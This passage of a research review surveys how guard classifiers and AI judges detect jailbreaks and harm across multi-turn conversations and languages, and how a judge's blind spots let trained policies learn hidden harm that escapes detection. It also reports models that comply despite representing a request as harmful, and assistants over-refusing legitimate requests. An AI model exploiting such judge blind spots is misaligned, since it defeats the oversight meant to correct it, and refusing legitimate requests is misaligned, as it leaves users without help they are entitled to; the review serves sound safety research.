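| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 36% | 22% |
| CompanionGuard, 8B | 74% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |

Qwen3Guard's recall is twice that of Llama Guard 3, mostly because it flags all items more readily, whether harmful or not. The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate is about 14 percentage points for both models and for the 20-billion-parameter guard classifier, so none of them separated harmful from harmless items well. The gap is 21 to 38 points for the three commercial models.

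The guard classifiers in the table used their own definitions of harm, which weren't written for companions. When Liao and colleagues supplied suitable rules, recall rose to 46% for gpt-oss-safeguard but fell to 16% for Llama Guard 3 and 30% for Qwen3Guard. Better instructions didn't help these two small judges, but training helped Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning it on almost 17,000 examples of the same kind produced CompanionGuard, whose gap of 47 points is the widest of all. CompanionGuard had an advantage because the same labeling process produced its training data and the test, but it also beat Llama Guard 3 on two sets of real companion conversations.

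Some of the false alarms are debatable. The safe items come from conversations that turned harmful one reply later, with a simulated user already pushing the companion in that direction. GPT-5.6 Luna may have been reacting to the direction of the conversation rather than to the latest reply. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts in the test also differed from many of its own labels. It had the finished conversation and the harmful behavior to look for when it made the labels, but not during the test.

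### A small detector trained on whole conversations

Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, built a detector for jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates an assistant into breaking its safety rules. A language model with 278 million parameters first processes each turn separately and summarizes it as a list of 768 numbers. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any turn. This avoids the computation needed to process the whole transcript as one long text.

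The test set had 14,038 conversations with a mean of 9.3 turns, and 5,856 of them were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B, whole conversation, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% | 0.607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.768 |
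| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |

The detector missed 8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model. Its F1 score was 0.07 higher, and it raised about half as many false alarms. Training probably explains much of this lead. The detector was trained on 98,626 labeled conversations. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, but these conversations still covered many of the same attack strategies as the test set and included harmless chats from some of the same collections. The Claude models had no comparable preparation for this labeling standard. The company behind the detector sells security products, so an independent test would be useful.

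An experiment on the detector itself gives clearer evidence of how much connecting the turns helps. Hu and colleagues replaced the second level with a plain average of the turn summaries and retrained the detector, so it still received every turn but could no longer relate one to another. Recall fell from 92% to 76%, and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

Llama 3.3 showed a similar pattern. It caught 36% of the jailbreaks when given the last four turns. When given the whole conversation and asked three separate questions about the user's intent, the potential harm and known manipulation tactics, it caught 37% if two of the three answers had to be positive. The prompts also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, but the extra turns clearly didn't solve the problem for this model.

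The detector can also miss harm in very long conversations because it keeps only the most recent 24 turns. The longest conversation in the test had 102 turns. If the man had mentioned his blocked number in the second message and asked about rehearsals fifty turns later, the detector would no longer have had the earlier message.

Picture stories pose a similar problem, because the hateful meaning depends on how one harmless panel follows another. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL received all the panels of each story together and caught 25.9% of the hateful ones, while Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%. Both raised almost no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 67.5% from the finished pictures, but 97.3% when it checked the user's accumulated text prompts at every turn, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless stories. The prompts may state connections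 that are hard to infer from the pictures, so the form of the history a judge receives can matter as well as the amount.

### Scoring the direction of a conversation

*TRACE* has the assistant do the judging itself. Before each reply, the assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, rereads the conversation and lists any signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11, such as emotional pressure, a claim to authority or a gradual narrowing toward a harmful subject. It then rates the plausibility of a benign reading and an adversarial reading of the user's aims, each from 1 to 10. Finally, it assigns a score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with limits or declines. Rating both readings is meant to keep the model from settling on one too early.

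Training penalized a score that was one point too low twice as much as one that was one point too high. The training conversations included 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse whenever a subject sounded dangerous.

Seven automated attack methods succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the same model without this training and 31.4% against the best alternative defense. The model still answered 93.3% of the harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal. Neither figure is recall or a false alarm rate. The same model scores the conversation and writes the reply, so an attack can fail because the score was right or because the reply happened to contain nothing useful. The model learned to imitate scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could also have learned that model's blind spots.

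### Harm in a model's internal representations

None of the detection tests above runs one small judge on the last turn alone and then on the full history, with everything else unchanged. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) comes closest, but it studies models' internal representations rather than their verdicts. The models were Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (9 billion), and the conversations came from three automated attack methods.

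A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Husieva and Alvarez recorded these numbers at the end of the user's message, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless conversations, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $v$ is a direction. The further a new conversation's numbers $h$ lie along $v$, the more harmful the conversation appears to be. AUROC again measures how well this position separates the two groups.

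Separation was weak in early turns and improved as the attacks went on. It was generally best when the model received the full conversation and worse when it received only the current message. Combining all the turns into one long message also tended to reduce separation, which suggests that the division into turns carries some information. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the late messages may have been more openly harmful, but that wouldn't explain why the same late message was easier to classify when the model also received the earlier turns.

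Probes are simple detectors that use a model's internal numbers instead of its answer. A probe trained on single prompts uses a direction in those numbers that Husieva and Alvarez found less reliable in conversations. Directions also differed between attack methods, and a direction from one method worked less well on another, so a probe trained on one kind of multi-turn attack may be weak against others. Husieva and Alvarez suggest these differences as one possible reason single-prompt probes fail, but they didn't build or test a new defense.

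The direction for harm was also only weakly related to the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. A model can apparently represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. If the same is true of judges, a small judge could miss harm even though the relevant information is present inside it. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test the three models as judges.

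### When the history clears the user

Earlier turns can also show that an alarming message is harmless. Suppose a woman asks how to find out whether a certain man has moved to her town. The question resembles a stalker's, but two messages earlier she explained that a court had ordered him to stay away from her. A judge given only the last turn would probably flag her question and rate a refusal above a reply that tells her whom to contact.

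*DailySafe* (2026) tests both effects of history by changing a single earlier message. In one case, the user first gives a vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 meters. The final request, which is the same in both versions, is about driving it into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 meters. Across 60 such cases, Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3% of trials when the danger was present and in 73% when it was absent. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17% and 85%. Both of these large assistants clearly used the history, but they often still did not support the plan when the history had removed the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the replies, including its own.

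Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied conversations in which users ask an alarming question first and explain themselves only afterward. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, has 398 questions that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, and 5,970 simulated conversations. For each question, they listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve that purpose, then counted how many an assistant provided. Like *DailySafe*, the benchmark measures assistants rather than judges.

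After the first question, 14 assistants provided between 10.5% and 37.6% of the useful information. By the end of conversations in which the user explained the purpose, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%. The smallest assistant, OLMo-3 with 7 billion parameters, went from 23% to 61%. Explaining the purpose made a reply more useful than that assistant's average, while protesting a refusal without adding information made it less useful.

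GPT-5.2, which judged harm in this study, also scored more replies as harmful after the explanations. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 8.4% to 44.7% for OLMo-3 7B, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters. Longer conversations offer more chances for a harmful reply, but average harm scores rose less in conversations without an explanation, so the explanations probably contributed.

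Whether all these replies were harmful depends on whether we accept the users' explanations. Zheng and colleagues took the harmless purposes from annotations that people had checked, so within the benchmark the users are honest, and some of the replies that GPT-5.2 counted as harmful may be appropriate. But a malicious user could give the same explanation, and a judge can't check it even with the full transcript. For example, the woman's court order would justify a helpful reply if it exists, but the man with the choirs could also claim to have one.

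## Tests in languages other than English

Most of the tests so far used English text. If the man looking for his former partner made his request openly but in Swahili, a judge could miss the harm for three reasons. It might not understand Swahili well enough. It might understand the request but have had no training on harmful examples in Swahili. Or recognizing the harm might require local knowledge, for instance if he named a women's refuge that only people in the area would recognize.

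Each explanation makes a different prediction. A judge that doesn't understand a language should also make mistakes in it on tasks unrelated to harm. A judge that only lacks harmful examples should improve with a little training. If the judge lacks local knowledge, translating the text into English shouldn't help much.

A model may also recognize harm without acting on it. Husieva and Alvarez found signs of this in multi-turn attacks, but they studied assistants rather than judges. None of the studies below checked whether a judge that rated a text safe had represented it internally as harmful.

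### Six judges in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether each of six judges gave the same verdict on a reply across six languages. The smallest judge of known size has 27 billion parameters, so the results apply only indirectly to small judges. Of the 356 prompts, 300 asked for advice or decisions in sensitive or regulated areas, such as an estimate of someone's credit score. The other 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm or crime. GPT-4o mini wrote all the replies in English, and Google Translate converted the prompts and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

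The table shows how consistently each judge answered "Is the response safe?" across the six languages. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how common each verdict is. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

| Judge | Alpha, violence | Matching verdicts, violence | Alpha, advice | Matching verdicts, advice |
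|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 95% | 0.46 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 85% | – | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 94% | 0.58 | 80% |
| Command A | 0.37 | 95% | 0.09 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.79 | 97% | 0.51 | 98% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.75 | 95% | 0.29 | 99% |

Measured by alpha, five of the six judges were more consistent across languages on violence than on advice. GPT-4o mini, which was also judging its own replies, has no alpha for advice because it gave every reply the same verdict in every language. Command A's verdicts on advice matched across languages 99% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. When almost every verdict is the same, verdicts often match by chance, and Command A's few exceptions rarely fell on the same reply in different languages.

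GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violence prompts or gave a standard disclaimer, and the judges found refusals easy to identify. Alpha between the six judges on whether a violence reply was a refusal was about 0.9 in every language. The higher consistency on violence therefore doesn't mean that the judges were good at recognizing violent content.

On whether a reply was safe, alpha between the judges ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French for violence. The fall from English to Telugu looks large in alpha (0.60 to 0.42), but the share of matching verdicts only went from 92% to 90%. For advice, alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages, including English, so language can't be the main cause of that disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the English advice unsafe on the ground that an AI model shouldn't give it, which is a difference in standards. (The published figures for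 French and Farsi advice are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error.)

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini reword each English advice reply in ten ways. For five of the six judges, rewording changed the safety verdict more often than translation did, although the difference was large only for Gemini, whose verdicts matched 78% of the time across rewordings and 87% across languages. Some rewordings made the advice more enthusiastic or more cautious, which could justify a different verdict. Even so, part of the apparent language effect may be sensitivity to any change in wording.

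None of these figures measures recall, because the replies had no ground-truth labels. A judge that passed every reply would be perfectly consistent. But one pair of verdicts shows how a miss can depend on language. Gemini labeled a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning.

### Recall before and after safety training

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured recall on labeled English prompts and their Google Translate versions in Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) flagged 59% of the ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages. It already missed 41% in English, so language accounts for only a small part of its misses. Recall fell much further for OpenAI's moderation service, from 60% to 29%.

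The next table covers all ten languages and includes jailbreak prompts. SeaLLM is a chat model trained on text from Southeast Asia, and NeMo is a ready-made safety framework that needs no fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from the reported precision, recall and number of prompts.

| Classifier | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49% | 3% |
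| SeaLLM, 7B | 15% | 1% |
| SeaLLM, 7B, with NeMo | 50% | 8% |
| SeaLLM, 7B, fine-tuned (SEALGuard) | 97% | 1% |
| SeaLLM, 1.5B, fine-tuned | 97% | 1% |

The smallest Llama Guard flagged harmless prompts as often as ordinary harmful ones, so its verdicts were no better than chance. It appears to have no language gap because it flagged 45% of the harmful prompts both in English and in the other languages.

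SeaLLM's results support the explanation that judges lack harmful examples in their training. It could already process the regional languages, but its recall was only 15% before safety training. Fine-tuning on 14,800 prompts, far too little text to teach a model nine languages, raised its recall to 97%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did almost as well, so small size wasn't an obstacle.

However, the overall figures don't separate English from the other languages. SeaLLM may have needed to learn how to classify harm in any language, rather than harm in Thai or Lao specifically. NeMo raised its recall to 50% without any training, so the way the developers posed the question also mattered. The 97% may also be too high, because most of the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, in both training and testing. The model could have learned to tell the datasets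 apart by style.

### From 13 training languages to 100

A judge may not need harmful examples in every language. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained two very small guard classifiers, with 279 million and 560 million parameters, on 13 languages and tested them on others. Both started from XLM-R, a model already trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. To choose the training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated the same sentences into all 100 and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represented those sentences. They then picked one or two widely used languages from each group and translated about 30,000 labeled English examples into them.

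The larger classifier had an average F1 score of 86.3% in English. In 11 lower-resource languages with no training examples, its scores ranged from 82.6% in Icelandic to 86.3% in Javanese. Bansal and Mishra say that the classifier supports 100 languages, but their detailed results for languages outside the training set cover only these 11 plus French, Italian and Portuguese.

Training examples from a related language can work as well as examples from the language itself. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% in Sindhi, compared with 85.6% for one trained on Sindhi. Examples from a more distant language work less well. In tests on six Indian languages, training on Hindi gave 86.3% and training on Chinese gave 82.7%. So the number of languages with harmful examples matters less than whether the model has some command of the target language and was trained on harmful examples in a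 similar one.

The Icelandic results suggest that comprehension still limits performance. Icelandic words take many forms, and XLM-R splits them into many small pieces. Bansal and Mishra think this makes the model's representation of Icelandic sentences less coherent.

A classifier can also get a high F1 score on harmful prompts and still flag harmless ones. The larger classifier scored 93% on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, but only 70% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words.

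### Two opposite failures in one guard classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, reports that in early tests, a guard classifier for user prompts missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones, but it gives no figures. The developers concluded that the classifier hadn't learned from harmful examples in those languages.

An early attempt to fix this caused the opposite error. The developers translated only the harmful prompts, so nearly all the non-Latin text in the training data was labeled "unsafe", and the classifier learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged "the weather is nice today" in Chinese as unsafe with almost complete certainty.

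The developers then paired each type of harmful prompt with harmless prompts on the same subject. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation can both contain the word "accelerant". They translated both kinds of prompt into 46 languages, so that neither the language nor the vocabulary would reveal the label. The final classifiers have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

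| Languages | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 4B | False alarms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | under 1% | 22% | under 1% | 16% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1% | 16% | 1% | 13% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1% | 23% | 2% | 18% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 2% | 23% | 3% | 18% |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 6% | 69% | 9% | 61% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 9% | 63% | 12% | 53% |

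The balanced examples only partly worked. Both classifiers missed few harmful prompts, and their false alarm rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script were close to those for English, which suggests that script no longer had much effect on their decisions. But elsewhere the developers use an English false alarm rate of 4% for the smaller classifier, and the rates for every other group were much higher than that.

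In the Indian and Southeast Asian languages, the smaller classifier flagged about two thirds of the harmless prompts. The larger one flagged somewhat fewer of them but missed more harmful prompts. If used as the judge in a training run, either would often rate a harmless reply in Hindi as harmful, although both were built to check users' prompts, not replies.

The developers blame the false alarms in the Indian and Southeast Asian groups on a shortage of harmful training examples, but their own data don't fit this explanation. Harmful examples make up 29% of the records for the Indian group and 30% for the Southeast Asian group, compared with 45% for English. The share is even lower for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25%), the European group (27%) and the Arabic-script group (28%), all of which had far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to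 cause misses than false alarms. Poor translations or the underlying model's weaker command of Indian and Southeast Asian languages could explain the result, but no experiment separates these possibilities.

### Judges that don't understand the language

The clearest evidence of poor comprehension comes from tasks that don't involve judging harm. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review and an automatic check had found accurate. The developers turned off the language-model check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so bad translations in those languages were more likely to end up in the training data.

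*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Igbo. The researchers asked large judges whether an assistant had written a requested article or refused. In most languages, the judges agreed with native speakers more than 85% of the time, but they agreed noticeably less often in Igbo. Two of the judges had 70 and 72 billion parameters, so even judges well above the size limit for a small judge can fail to understand a language.

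### False claims and local knowledge

The articles in that study were about false claims that native speakers had collected from fact-checkers in eight regions, including Cameroon, Nepal and Iran. Khan and colleagues turned the claims into requests for news articles, translated them by hand into eight languages, and substituted the names of other countries, cities and people to produce 83,660 requests per language. The table gives the percentage of requests that two guard classifiers flagged as unsafe.

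| Language | Llama Guard 3, 8B | ShieldGemma, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 6% |
| Arabic | 47% | 4% |
| French | 38% | 4% |
| Turkish | 34% | 5% |
| Urdu | 50% | 3% |
| Farsi | 32% | 5% |
| Nepali | 42% | 2% |
| Igbo | 9% | 0% |

The 27-billion-parameter classifier flagged far fewer requests than the 8-billion one in every language. But these percentages count flags raised for any reason, including a politician's name or an offensive phrase, so they don't show how often a classifier recognized that a claim was false. Khan and colleagues also wrote 400 requests based on true claims, but they report results on those only for a separate fact-checking system, so the classifiers' false alarm rates are unknown. Llama Guard 3's 50% in Urdu therefore doesn't mean that it works better in Urdu than in English. It may just flag more Urdu text, as HaloGuard did with Hindi and other Indian languages.

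The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size either, because Llama Guard 3 used its built-in categories, which include defamation, while ShieldGemma received a short rule against demonstrably false claims. Two earlier Llama Guard models with 7 and 8 billion parameters flagged only 4% and 6% of the English requests. Khan and colleagues attribute most of the later increase to the new defamation category. The definition of harm probably mattered more here than the number of parameters.

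A judge also needs facts to recognize a false claim. The fact-checking system, which searched the web for evidence, was often most accurate when it searched in the language of the region a claim was about. For example, it was more accurate about Nepal when it searched in Nepali than in most other languages. This fits the local-knowledge explanation, since a judge that understands a request perfectly may still not know whether a disease outbreak happened in a particular district.

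Bansal and Mishra found a similar pattern for culturally specific harm. On IndicSafe, whose safety labels are based on Indian norms, their larger classifier scored 82% in the original languages and 85% on English translations. Translation raised the score by only three points, so understanding the language was a minor part of the difficulty.

Scores were much lower on Cultural Kaleidoscope, another set based on regional norms. Llama Guard scored 27% there, compared with 82% on the English version of IndicSafe. The larger CREST classifier scored 57%, while the smaller one, with half the parameters, scored 69%. WalledGuard, which was built only for English, scored 67%. The low scores could be due to a lack of local knowledge or to a difference between the classifiers' standards of harm and the labelers'.

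### Translated, native and mixed-language text

Apart from the false claims and the two cultural datasets, most of the test material described above was written in English and then machine-translated. This makes languages easier to compare, because each version is supposed to have the same meaning, but it limits the tests to things English speakers had already written. Translating an English restaurant review, for example, would not have produced the coded Chinese complaint that Wan and colleagues studied.

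Translation can also remove the wording that makes harm hard to recognize. HaloGuard's developers found that language models tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished, formal sentences, so they told the translator to identify each prompt's tone and then preserve it. A test set made without this precaution probably contains less slang and euphemism than real messages do. If the translator softens a request, a judge that passes it may be right about the text it received. The recall figures for Lao or Burmese therefore mainly reflect plainly worded harm. None of these studies compares implicit with explicit harm in the same language.

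Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Bansal and Mishra tested guard classifiers on harmful prompts written this way. The smaller CREST classifier had an F1 score of 93% and the larger one 92%, compared with 77% for Llama Guard 3, which has at least 14 times as many parameters. DuoGuard, a half-billion-parameter classifier that supports 29 languages, scored only 53%, so neither small size nor the number of supported languages predicts a classifier's score. The prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so these scores are little help in estimating how often the classifiers would flag an ordinary mixed-language message. HaloGuard's training examples were each in a single language, and its developers acknowledge that the examples only partly cover attacks that mix languages, such as Hindi and English or Tagalog and English.

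## How a missed harm can reach the trained model

The tests described so far measured how often judges miss harm in fixed texts. They can't show what happens to a model trained on those judges' labels, because training averages out some errors and amplifies others. Which happens depends largely on whether the judge's errors are random or fall mainly on one class of replies.

### From labels to a reward gap

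To turn preference labels into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the scores relate to the labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

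$$P = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Solving for the gap gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A reward model's training loss is lowest when the gaps between its scores match the frequencies in the labels. If a judge prefers the safe reply to the harmful one in 90% of comparisons, the matching gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 in favor of the safe reply. If it prefers each half the time, the gap is zero. With enough labels, a flexible reward model will therefore reproduce the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. DPO fits the same gaps but stores them in the policy's probabilities.

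### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose something flips each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the replies contain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyze this case. If a share $P$ of the original labels favors the safe reply, the share after flipping is

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P), \quad\text{so}\quad P_\varepsilon - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(P - \tfrac12\big)$$

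As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so most labels still favor the same reply and the reward model still ranks it higher, but by a smaller gap. With $P$ at 90%, a flip rate of 20% leaves 74% of labels favoring the safe reply and shrinks the gap from 2.2 to 1.05. A flip rate of 40% leaves 58% and a gap of 0.32.

A smaller gap is also harder to estimate from limited data. Chowdhury and his co-authors derive an upper bound on the error of a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Compared with having no flipped labels, keeping the bound the same would take about 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

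Random labeling errors can make a trained policy substantially worse when the number of labels is fixed. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped some of the labels on 19,852 pairs of chatbot replies and used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then compared this policy's replies with those of a policy trained on the original labels. The policy trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped, and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. The labels concerned the general quality of replies, not harm specifically.

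### A blind spot can remove or reverse it

Among the kinds of harm a judge often misses, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones even if most of its labels overall are correct. The invented judge from the earlier table flags 95% of openly harmful replies and 32.5% of those with hidden harm. Suppose that, when comparing a harmful reply with a safe one, it always picks the safe reply if it detects the harm. If it misses the harm, it picks the harmful reply 95% of the time because that reply answers the question more fully, as the list of choirs did.

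For open harm, fewer than 5% of the labels favor the harmful reply, and the fitted gap is about 3.0 toward safety. For hidden harm, 64% of the labels favor the harmful reply, so the gap is ln(64/36), or about 0.58 toward harm.

If 60% of the pairs contain open harm and 40% hidden harm, this judge mislabels about 28% of all pairs. If those errors were spread evenly, the gap would be about 0.92 toward safety for both kinds of harm. More labels from the same judge wouldn't correct the gap.

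The reversal also depends on the judge's preference for fuller answers. If the judge chose at random whenever it missed the harm, only about 34% of labels would favor hidden harm, and the gap would still favor safe replies. If it never recognized the harm and always chose at random, there would be no gap. Missing the harm can therefore weaken or remove the penalty by itself, but the penalty reverses only if the judge also favors some other quality that harmful replies tend to have, plausibly helpfulness.

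Luo and his co-authors also simulated random and systematic errors by flipping preference labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They then measured the angle between the fitted preference and the true one. A smaller angle means the model's relative weights for the features are closer to correct, regardless of the overall size of the gaps. The angle averaged 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips. Correcting for the overall flip rate reduced the total error in both cases but barely changed the angle. A developer who knows only that a judge is wrong 28% of the time therefore can't correct a blind spot by adjusting for that number.

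Human labelers can cause the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when a rater's state affects their judgment on certain kinds of prompts, it shifts the labels in a consistent direction, and the reward model is likely to learn that shift.

### From the reward gap to the policy

Training then maximizes the KL-penalized reward introduced earlier. Rafailov and his co-authors give the best possible policy for each prompt as

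$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight, $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty, so the reward changes the policy more.

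The next table applies this formula to a hypothetical policy with made-up numbers. At the start, 70% of its replies to a set of prompts are safe, 25% contain harm that the judge catches, and 5% contain harm that the judge misses. Safe replies have a reward of 0. Caught harm has a reward of $-3\beta$, which gives it a weight of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The three cases differ only in the reward for missed harm.

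| Share of replies | Start | (a) Missed harm: 0 | (b) Missed harm: $+\beta$ | (c) Missed harm: $-1.5\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 91.8% | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Caught harm | 25% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Missed harm | 5% | 6.6% | 16.0% | 1.5% |
| All harm | 30% | 8.2% | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| Missed harm as a share of all harm | 17% | 80% | 92% | 47% |

In case (a), the reward model scores missed harm the same as a safe reply, so the policy has no incentive to favor missed harm over safe replies. Missed harm still rises from 5% to 6.6% of replies, because training makes caught harm less likely and the lost probability is split between safe replies and missed harm in proportion to their starting shares.

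In case (b), the harmful replies get a bonus of $\beta$ because they look helpful, and missed harm more than triples. The gap of 0.58 from the earlier example would have a smaller effect, raising missed harm to about 11% with $\beta$ set to 1.

In case (c), the reward model has learned from open harm to give low scores to certain subjects or kinds of instruction, so it also applies half the penalty to hidden harm. Missed harm falls to 1.5% of replies, but it now makes up almost half of the remaining harm because caught harm has fallen much further.

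Lee, Moon and colleagues named these two outcomes and also measured them in training runs. In **concentration**, the amount of missed harm falls but its share of the remaining harm rises, as in case (c). In **escape**, the amount of missed harm rises, as in (a) and (b). Neither the share nor the total amount of harm is enough on its own to distinguish them, because the share rises and the total falls in all three cases.

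In the invented policy, only a small part of the penalty has to carry over to prevent escape. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a study of why chatbots learn to agree with users' false beliefs, proves a general rule. Under the formula above, a behavior becomes more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average weight, $\exp(r/\beta)$, than replies that don't. The average weight of all the other replies in the invented policy is 0.75, so missed harm becomes rarer if its weight is below 0.75, which means a penalty of more than about $0.29\beta$. A penalty between $0.29\beta$ and $3\beta$ results in concentration. Escape happens only if the reward model gives hidden harm a smaller penalty than $0.29\beta$ or favors it.

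Hidden harm can become more common even when its average reward is negative, because the rule uses the average weight, not the average reward. Suppose nine in ten replies with hidden harm get a penalty of $3\beta$, but the tenth is so polished that it gets a bonus of $3\beta$. The average reward is $-2.4\beta$, which looks like an adequate penalty. But the average weight is about 2.05, so hidden harm becomes more common, almost entirely in its polished form.

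### Overoptimization

The amount of harm also depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. If the developer halves $\beta$ and keeps the rewards in case (b) fixed, missed harm rises from 16% to about 35% of replies, and total harm is higher than before training. In case (a), missed harm cannot exceed 6.7% of replies however small $\beta$ becomes, because training doesn't change the ratio of missed harm to safe replies.

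Overoptimization is the usual name for the point at which a higher score from an imperfect measure comes with a worse true result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on general instructions, not on harm. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human labelers, and its score counted as the true one. Its labels trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When a policy with 1.2 billion parameters learned to maximize a smaller model's score, its true score first rose and then fell. They described the curve as

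$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in true score and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constant $a$ sets the early gains, and $b$ sets how quickly they turn into losses. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before its true score fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

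Random error alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Gao and his co-authors show that if a reward model's score is the true score plus ordinary independent noise, optimizing for it raises the true score less than expected but never lowers it. They mainly attribute the fall to the policy moving toward replies unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores are less reliable. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

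A judge's blind spot adds another source of error. In that experiment, the labels were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from the smaller reward models failing to copy the large one. In RLAIF, the judge takes the place of the large model, so even a reward model that copied the judge perfectly would copy its blind spot. A developer who checked the policy with the same judge wouldn't notice it.

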